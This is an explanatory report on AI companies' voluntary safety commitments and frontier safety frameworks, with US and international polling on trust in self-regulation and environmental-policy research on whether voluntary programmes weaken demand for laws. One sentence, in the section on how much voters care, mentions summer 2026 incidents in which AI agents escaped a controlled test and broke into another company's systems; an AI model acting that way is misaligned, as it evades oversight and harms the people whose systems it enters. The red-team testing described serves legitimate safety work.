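# Public and policymaker scrutiny of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

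## What have AI developers promised, and what does scrutiny of a promise involve?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law required. Some are short pledges that several companies made together at a government's invitation. Others are long technical documents called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models), in which one company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what protections follow, and when it would hold a model back. The most recent joint pledge is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

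In the United States, these promises have served a purpose that legislation serves in other industries. A year after the first of them, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described voluntary commitments as still the main source of safety measures, with no binding federal rules to make companies follow through. So it matters whether anyone outside the companies holds them to their promises, and that depends a good deal on how the promises are worded.

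### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves the fact sheet on the commitments as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

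Under safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with governments and each other. Under security, they promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under trust, the remaining four promises were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Companies now mostly publish these reports as system cards, which are released with a model and cover its tests, risks and safeguards.

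According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

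Where the companies' commitments concerned particular models, the full text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* limited them to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that those commitments never covered. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed this threshold for the September round, to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody was responsible for deciding when that had happened.

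The preamble to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) called the commitments only a first step toward binding obligations, and in September the administration called them a bridge to government action. But as Wang and colleagues note, the government set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did and no penalty for doing nothing. The wording was so loose that the researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score the companies. Only the commitment on public reporting required a company to publish evidence that an outsider could use.

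### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months after the first White House signing, the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named 16 signatories. Nine had also signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included Zhipu.ai of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral of France and Elon Musk's xAI.

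The text, preserved as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates the White House list in a single paragraph and then adds new commitments. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models' risks below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. The companies also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

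That last clause is the strongest commitment in the document, but it comes with many qualifications. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging its risks and its adherence to the framework, so a company with no outside involvement could comply by saying so.

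The list of signatories grew to 20, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that names were added in February 2025. Companies were slower to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had more than doubled within the year.

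### What a framework contains

The fullest comparison of the twelve frameworks is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has some involvement in the subject. It proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. METR identified nine recurring elements and counted how many of the twelve contained each.

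| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would not release a model | 9 |
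| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Efforts to draw out everything a model can do in tests | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside oversees the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it revises the framework | 12 |

The first five rows matter most. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, most often helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or automating AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place while it is still developing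 the model.

Weight security protects the model's weights from thieves, from criminal gangs to foreign intelligence services. Deployment safeguards limit misuse by customers. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors its output, or restricts who may use it. Deployment safeguards depend on weight security, because a thief who has the model's weights can remove its refusals.

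The conditions for halting work would be the hardest part of a framework to keep, and the frameworks differ on them. METR's counts record whether a framework includes an element, not how firm it is. Meta's framework has a four-step procedure for a model that crosses its critical threshold, ending with a halt to development until the company finds adequate protections. METR counts Nvidia's framework in the same category because of a phrase about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Only six of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting both deployment and development, though the Seoul text had covered both.

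### One model, from test to release

An invented model, Kestrel, illustrates how the parts fit together. Its developer's framework combines clauses common in real frameworks, and the ability in question is hacking. The company judges itself at each numbered step.

1. Is Kestrel new enough to need a full test? Frameworks have triggers for this. In the version of Anthropic's that METR compared, the trigger was roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. The developer does the estimating, and decides that Kestrel qualifies.

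2. Which tests, and how hard should the testers push? The developer's staff switch off Kestrel's training to refuse, give it hacking tools and set it loose on 40 mock company networks. It breaks into 14. With better tools or another month it might have managed 20. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, for just this reason.

3. Does 14 out of 40 cross the threshold? The threshold is a sentence about attacking well-protected targets with little human guidance, and the framework has no rule for converting a score into that sentence. The staff conclude that they cannot rule it out, and the company proceeds as though Kestrel had crossed. A numerical threshold would leave less room at this step. xAI's framework has one: its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But xAI built that set of questions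 itself, with help from an outside group, so part of the discretion has only moved back to step 2.

4. Are the safeguards good enough? The company locks down the weights, adds monitoring, and plans to offer Kestrel only to vetted security firms. Hired testers get past the protections in 2 attempts out of 50. Someone at the company has to decide whether two is few enough.

5. Who approves the release? An internal safety group recommends going ahead, and the chief executive agrees. He could have overruled it. Under OpenAI's framework the chief executive, or a person he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains.

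6. Does the rule stand? Had the testers got through 30 times, the halting condition would have applied, and Kestrel would have stayed in the laboratory. The company could also have revised the condition. All twelve frameworks allow for updates, and in August 2026, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

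That same month OpenAI went through something close to steps 3 and 4 with a real model. Astra, then unreleased, performed so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its security, paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new standard, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already each added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models could help with biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

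A company that judges itself is not always lenient. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It also wrote that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. It named its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board as possible reviewers and overseers of those decisions. Outsiders learn when the company decided to be careful, but they are much less likely to learn about a close decision to proceed.

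### Noticing, checking, contesting, attaching a cost

Scrutiny of a promise requires someone to notice it, check whether the company keeps it, challenge it publicly if it is weak or broken, and impose consequences for the failure.

Noticing that a promise has not been kept takes little more than attention, and journalists and watchdog groups do most of this work. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, also lists the signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not produced one, including Mistral and Zhipu. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) mentioned an earlier pledge to let the British government test models before release. Politico had found that three of the four developers that made the pledge had not yet done so. Few voters will look for either fact themselves, so they depend on others to report it.

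Checking is harder, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies for a project called AI Lab Watch, reviewed the White House commitments a year after they were made. He told Transformer that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded flaws in its models, but that the commitment was worded so vaguely that a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, noted that companies claimed to have red-teamed their models thoroughly, but the public saw neither the results nor what the testers had looked for.

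Employees can see internal work that is hidden from outsiders. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Legislators and regulators can demand documents where the law gives them the power. Outside testers such as METR need developers' permission to examine their models. METR's *Featured Research* states that the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments but relies on developers for access, which a company that dislikes the findings could presumably withdraw.

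Contesting a promise requires no access, and it began at once. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described the commitments as unenforceable in July 2023. Three days after the signing, Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, complained in a commentary that the administration had produced mostly nonbinding statements and that going further would take an act of Congress (CNAS, 2023). Even the official announcement of the Seoul commitments included a caveat from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

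Far fewer people can penalize a developer for breaking a promise. A critical article may embarrass the company, and employees can resign, which harms it if skilled staff are scarce. Investors can withhold money or vote against directors. Voters have no direct power over an AI developer, but they can make politicians care about the issue. Legislators can turn a promise into a legal duty, as California and the European Union have since done with parts of the frameworks, and a regulator can then punish a breach. Without such a law, a regulator has to find an older rule that happens to apply. Chris Painter of METR was referring to this gap when he told Transformer that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

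Different people usually do the different parts of scrutiny, and a promise can get plenty of one part and none of another. Stein-Perlman noticed, checked and contested the reward schemes but could not penalize anyone over them. A legislator can impose penalties but may never have heard of the schemes.

The statement that the public or policymakers "accept the promises without challenge" can be true of one audience and false of another on the same day. Specialists objected to the White House commitments within the week. A voter who saw only the headline, that the big AI companies had agreed to test their products, might have raised no objection, either because he approved or because nobody had told him the promise was unenforceable. A member of Congress might attack the commitments in a speech and then vote for no law, which could count as either challenge or acceptance. Ben Garfinkel, director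 of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted on the day of the Seoul announcement that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. If they do, the public will rely largely on other people's readings of the companies' frameworks, since the companies write them in specialist language and may keep the most sensitive parts private.

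## Does the public trust AI developers to police themselves?

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and they felt this way before the companies had made most of their promises. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters, and 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. YouGov finished its interviews on 21 July, the day President Biden convened the first companies at the White House, so those voters can hardly have been judging how well the companies kept their commitments.

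Polls from 2026 show that the distrust has lasted, but their questions differ too much to establish a trend. The results are also harder to interpret than the headlines suggest, because people can distrust AI companies without knowing that the companies have promised anything.

### The polls of 2026

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Many lacked confidence that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. When they had to choose, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly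 than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite.

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

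In a third national poll, released by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 8 October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers measure worry about the technology, not distrust of the companies. By then the heads of several AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, so people who thought AI was moving too fast might have agreed with them, and might even have trusted them more for saying so.

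In a poll it funded itself, the survey firm Verasight came closest to asking about the companies' motives. On 18 and 19 June, it asked 1,690 adults about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. The margin of error was 2.8 points. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% to do both equally. The other 33% were unsure or lacked the information to judge.

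This result reflects badly on the companies, but Verasight included a motive in each of the opposing answers: companies shaping regulations in their favour in the first, and companies genuinely trying to prevent harm in the second. The list may have suggested a motive that some respondents had not thought of before. The question was also about laws that companies would like to see. Verasight did not ask about non-binding safety promises, which might meet with more or less suspicion than a proposed law.

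### Voluntary or required?

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and published its questions in full in *AI Toplines* (2026). In one question, it asked respondents to choose between two ways of reviewing advanced models. Under "voluntary review", companies could choose whether to let the federal government test a model before release, while under "required review" they would have to submit it.

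Another question described something very similar to a frontier safety framework. Under "company-led safety standards", AI companies would develop and follow their own standards and evaluate their own compliance. The alternative was for the federal government to set the standards and evaluate compliance. The table shows the answers to both questions and to three similar ones.

| Choice | Poll | Government or required, % | Company or voluntary, % | Unsure, % |
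|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary review before release | AI Policy Institute | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Formal government review, or reliance mostly on companies' own tests | AI Policy Institute | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| Final say when government and companies disagree over safety | Verasight | 49 | 16 | 35 |
| Trusted more to determine whether a particular model is safe: US government or Anthropic | Verasight | 30 | 14 | 56 |

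The government leads in every row, by at least two to one. But the first three rows come from the AI Policy Institute, which has a stake in the answer. An earlier release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, says the institute was founded to advocate for ethical oversight of AI. A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and their order. In this poll, respondents read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, in a question on government testing, before they chose between voluntary and required review. The institute also recruited from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and a margin of error does not capture how such people differ from everyone else.

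Pollsters without that stake have found much the same, so the direction of opinion doesn't seem to depend on the advocates' poll. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in the state between 7 and 15 October for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), which had a margin of error of 3.1 points. Nearly seven in ten thought the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. In a national Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

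The size of the majority is much less certain. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the June survey, compared eight ways of asking about federal oversight and found support ranging from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when the only alternative was no regulation of AI systems. It was lowest for government testing of models for national security risks, in a question that included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower American development.

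The alternative offered can matter even more. In the same survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the other option was no regulation, but only 21% did when the other option was mandatory safety measures.

The questions about self-regulation have the same problem. Respondents could choose only between companies checking their own work and the government checking it. They were never offered a voluntary programme with outside auditors and published results, which is roughly what the companies now say they are building. Experiments on environmental policy have tested how people respond to more substantial voluntary programmes like this, but the AI polls cannot show how many of the 65% would have settled for one.

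The polls also disagree on which generation is more wary. In the June survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over, and only half of the younger group preferred required review. In the AP-NORC poll, concern was higher among people under 30 than among those over 60. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll likewise found that 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The institute polled likely voters while the others polled all adults, and the questions differed, so the disagreement may be due more to method than to age.

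### Whom Americans would trust instead

Asking people to choose between government and companies also leaves out those who would prefer neither, or both. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Toccoa, Georgia, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that regulation has "got to be dual", with the government and the companies both accountable.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, gave people more options. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. It first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest score and 78% gave a six or more.

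Respondents also chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems from seven options: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the people who picked a form of governance, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, and each partnership was more popular than the US government or private firms.

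This suggests that Americans don't simply want the government in charge. It also doesn't show that they want to exclude companies, since a public-private partnership includes them. Respondents who cared more about monitoring were less likely to choose private firms and more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but someone who distrusted every institution on the list would also have chosen it, and there was no "don't know" option to separate the two groups. Managing and operating AI systems is also a much bigger job than inspecting them, so a voter might oppose the federal government running a frontier model and still want federal inspectors to test it.

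Americans also doubt the government's competence on AI. In a mid-May CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought US government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents most trusted independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Two-thirds wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

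These answers are consistent if people mainly object to a company judging itself. People prefer the government to the company when those are the only choices, but fewer choose the government when an independent reviewer is also an option. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, nine points more than supported letting the federal government block a risky one. On this reading, an external audit (a check by a body outside the company) would meet much of the public's objection. These pollsters did not ask whether people would accept an auditor whom the company had chosen or could dismiss.

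### An experiment in seven countries

Another weakness of ordinary polls is that respondents can favour safety, innovation and independence all at once. A conjoint experiment makes them trade such things off. Researchers describe two imaginary proposals, each with several randomly assigned features, and ask which one the respondent prefers. One choice reveals little, because the proposals may differ in several ways. Over thousands of choices, the other features balance out, and the researchers can see how much each feature adds to a proposal's chances of being chosen.

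*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposed regulation aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, was developed by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

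A respondent might therefore have had to choose between a national safety regulation developed by the government and an international innovation regulation developed by technology firms. Someone who cared most about safety but preferred international rules would have had to give up one of them. Each person made nine such choices, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and also rated every proposal from 1 to 7.

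Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals with a safety purpose about 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation purpose. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms, but only by roughly three points.

Those gaps are smaller than the margins in a direct contest, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same value on a given feature, so that feature could not affect the choice. Dividing each gap by the remaining 57% gives an estimated split, among pairs that did differ, of about 60 to 40 for safety over innovation and only about 53 to 47 for government over firms.

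This preference is much weaker than the one in the June survey of American voters, partly because the experiment covered more countries. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government authorities. Those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg link the openness to private authority in Brazil and South Africa to earlier research that found people look to alternatives where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology. Preferences also varied by subject, and respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace.

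Even the less popular features earned average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people were willing to support regulation that technology firms had developed, though they liked it a little less. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulating AI. People who trusted the firms seem to have wanted regulation about as much as people who did not, which suggests that distrust of the companies does not explain the demand for rules. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more strongly.

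The experiment provides only limited evidence about safety promises. Its technology firms develop a regulation, whereas companies make voluntary commitments when there is no regulation. None of its three subjects is catastrophic misuse, which is what frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with.

### Awareness of the promises

No pollster appears to have asked people whether they have heard of the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or any company's frontier safety framework, or whether they know what these contain. The evidence on public awareness is therefore indirect.

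The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports that leading AI developers wanted a slowdown and more oversight. That was one of the biggest technology stories of September 2026, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, so the figure doesn't show how many people could describe a capability threshold.

Verasight's results are more revealing because it let people say they did not know. When it asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. There were no such answers to its questions on whether people supported or opposed specific rules. For example, 89% supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results and 11% opposed it. Those answers add up to 100%, so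 respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. Many of the same people might have hesitated if Verasight had asked which companies already publish such results.

Pollsters could easily run a better test of awareness of the safety frameworks, perhaps by asking people to pick the real commitment from a list that includes some invented ones. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly checked their respondents' knowledge of AI with three factual questions, one of which had Anthropic as its answer, and found that people who knew more were more supportive of regulation.

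Quinnipiac's finding that 86% supported independent standards does not show what the public thought of the accord that six companies signed at the White House. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September, the day after the signing, and news reports mentioned the two together, but the interviews had ended on 27 September. Even later interviews could not have settled what people thought of the accord, because the question combined independent standards with a legal requirement to meet them. The accord included outside assessment but no legal requirement, so someone who supported Quinnipiac's proposal might have welcomed the accord as half of what they wanted or dismissed it because it was not legally binding.

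The Georgia poll began after the signing, and voters there still preferred government regulation. But they were answering a general question, and a single poll in one state cannot show whether the accord changed anyone's mind.

### How much voters care

A widespread opinion can have little political effect if few people vote on it. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues above AI.

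That poll came before the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems, so the 6% may be out of date. By October, according to Navigator Research, more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though AI still ranked behind issues such as inflation and the economy.

AI became an issue in the midterm elections that November, in large part because of data centres. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% said they would oppose one in their own community, up from 65% in March, and Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. Data centres affect electricity bills and the look of a neighbourhood, and voters can see for themselves when one is being built nearby, without relying on journalists or watchdog groups. A candidate could satisfy many of the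 voters who were angry about AI by opposing the local data centre, without taking a position on whether the companies were keeping their safety promises.

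## Do voluntary programmes weaken the demand for regulation?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but few of them decide their vote on it, and they might lose interest in a law if the companies seemed to be dealing with the problem themselves. The name for this effect is political pre-emption: a voluntary programme lowers the demand for a law. (The legal doctrine of pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law, is a separate matter.)

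If voluntary programmes greatly weaken the demand for regulation, a company can keep a weak promise and still leave the public worse off, because the promise replaced a stronger law. No published experiment appears to have tested this effect with AI safety promises. The best evidence comes from environmental policy, where researchers have asked people whether they still want a law once companies have acted on their own.

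### Three predictions

A voluntary step could lower the demand for a law, raise it, or leave it where it was.

Voluntary programmes could weaken the demand for regulation because winning a law takes money, time and organisation. People will make that effort only if the law would improve things enough to justify it, so an industry can avoid a law by making just enough improvements itself that the remaining ones are not worth campaigning for. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, analyses this strategy.

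Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If the industry does nothing, people campaign because they would gain a net 6. If the industry volunteers measures worth 6, a law would add only 4, which just covers the cost of the campaign, so people don't campaign. The industry gives up 6 instead of 10, and the public is no worse off, since it gets 6 either way.

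Suppose regulation would be worth 10 to the public. If campaigning for it would cost 8, the industry need only offer voluntary measures worth 2 to prevent a campaign. The harder it is for the public to organise, the less the industry has to offer. This assumes that people can tell what the measures are worth. If the campaign would cost 4, and measures worth 2 appear to be worth 6, people don't campaign, and they get 2 instead of the 6 they would have gained after the campaign's cost.

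Whether a voluntary programme hurts campaigners also depends on what they could have had instead. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled a contest between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When no regulator is active, the firm self-regulates to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists and harms the firm. When a regulator is active, the firm self-regulates to avoid public regulation, which benefits the firm and harms the activists. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but causes delay. In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad (2015) added that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely without a regulator and public regulation more likely with one. By this reasoning, the same AI safety promise could help campaigners while Congress has no intention of legislating, but hurt them once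 Congress intends to act.

A voluntary step could instead raise the demand for a law. A company that changes its practices concedes that something needed changing and shows that the change is affordable. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether corporate action leads people to think an issue needs regulation. They also mention a theory that some firms adopt expensive measures hoping to trigger tougher rules that would raise their rivals' costs.

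People may also not believe the company, in which case their demand for regulation stays the same. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) expresses demand for additional regulation as R(P(L), M(L)), where L is how much people think companies are already doing, P is the good they expect further government policy to do, and M is what they think it would cost companies to do more. A higher L lowers P and raises M, and both changes reduce demand. But L depends on whether the measures seem effective and the companies seem credible, so a promise nobody believes leaves L unchanged.

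### An experiment on six environmental issues

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran the main test of the first argument, that voluntary programmes lower demand for regulation. They define private regulation as voluntary efforts by firms to restrain their own behaviour. They suspected that firms could use modest efforts of this kind to prevent stricter laws.

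They asked about six issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may harm bees), plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds. The proposed laws were severe. Five were bans, and the sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

On plastic packaging, for example, respondents first read a sentence or two for and against a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, and said whether the government should impose one. They then answered the same question under two hypothetical scenarios. One asked them to suppose that all food and beverage manufacturers voluntarily made their containers from at least 70% recycled plastic, and the other that only half did so while the rest did nothing. Some respondents considered the half-industry scenario first, and some read about 30% recycled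 plastic instead of 70%. The researchers converted answers from a seven-point scale into a score from 0 to 100.

The experiment varied the breadth and depth of voluntary programmes. Breadth is the share of an industry that joins, which was either all or half. Depth is how far the programme goes beyond existing practice. In *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra and colleagues explain how they set the levels of depth. Most consumer goods companies used less than 10% recycled material, and some had pledged between 25% and 50%, so 30% counted as shallow and 70% as deep. For the insecticides, the shallow programme offered farmers free training in safe use, which went only slightly beyond the instructions already legally required on labels. In the deep programme, manufacturers also refused to sell to farmers whose crops attract bees.

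Malhotra and colleagues ran the experiment on four groups between 2013 and 2015. Two were groups of activists. One was made up of people who had joined, donated to or signed up for political alerts from the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and the other of people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The remaining two groups were a sample of American adults, weighted to match the population, and a sample of government officials. The table shows the fall in average support for regulation. The figures for shallow action and for half the industry are approximate.

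| Group | People | All companies, deep action | All companies, shallow action | Half the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 2,374 | 20 | 14 | 2 to 3 |
| Petition signatories | 1,722 | 18 | 11 | 0 to 1 |
| Citizens | 1,708 | 10 | 10 | Little change |
| Officials | 923 | 11 | 9 | 0 to 1 |

Support for a law fell in all four groups when every company in the industry acted, but hardly changed when only half of them did. Activists changed their minds the most, perhaps because they had wanted regulation more strongly to begin with, so their support had more room to drop. They also gave companies more credit for deep action than for shallow action, while citizens and officials hardly distinguished between the two.

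Citizens and officials may still care about depth. Nobody saw the deep and shallow programmes for the same issue side by side. To judge whether 30% recycled plastic in containers is a lot, a respondent has to know what companies do already, and most people don't. Seeing that "half" is less than "all" takes no background knowledge. The activists may have known more, or been more suspicious.

Asking people the same question three times might also encourage them to change their answers, because they can guess what the researchers are looking for. Malhotra and colleagues checked for this in March 2018 with two new samples of American adults, 2,016 for the insecticides study and 2,012 for the tuna study. They asked some people about the law only once, after describing a voluntary programme, and compared their answers with those of people who had read about no programme. Reading about a programme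 reduced support for the law by about as much as before, and the public again did not distinguish deep programmes from shallow ones.

### The last few companies

Voluntary programmes had barely reduced support for regulation when half the industry took part, but had reduced it considerably when every company did. To test the levels in between, Malhotra and colleagues surveyed 608 more officials in October 2016 on four of the issues, with participation set at 50%, 55%, 75%, 95% or 100% of companies. Support for regulation fell by 1 point when 55% of companies took part, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%.

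More than a third of the full drop in support for regulation came from the last 5% of companies taking part, but this share varied by issue. On fuel efficiency, support fell by about 6 points when 95% of car companies took part and about 15 when all of them did. On plastic packaging, the corresponding falls were about 10 and 11 points.

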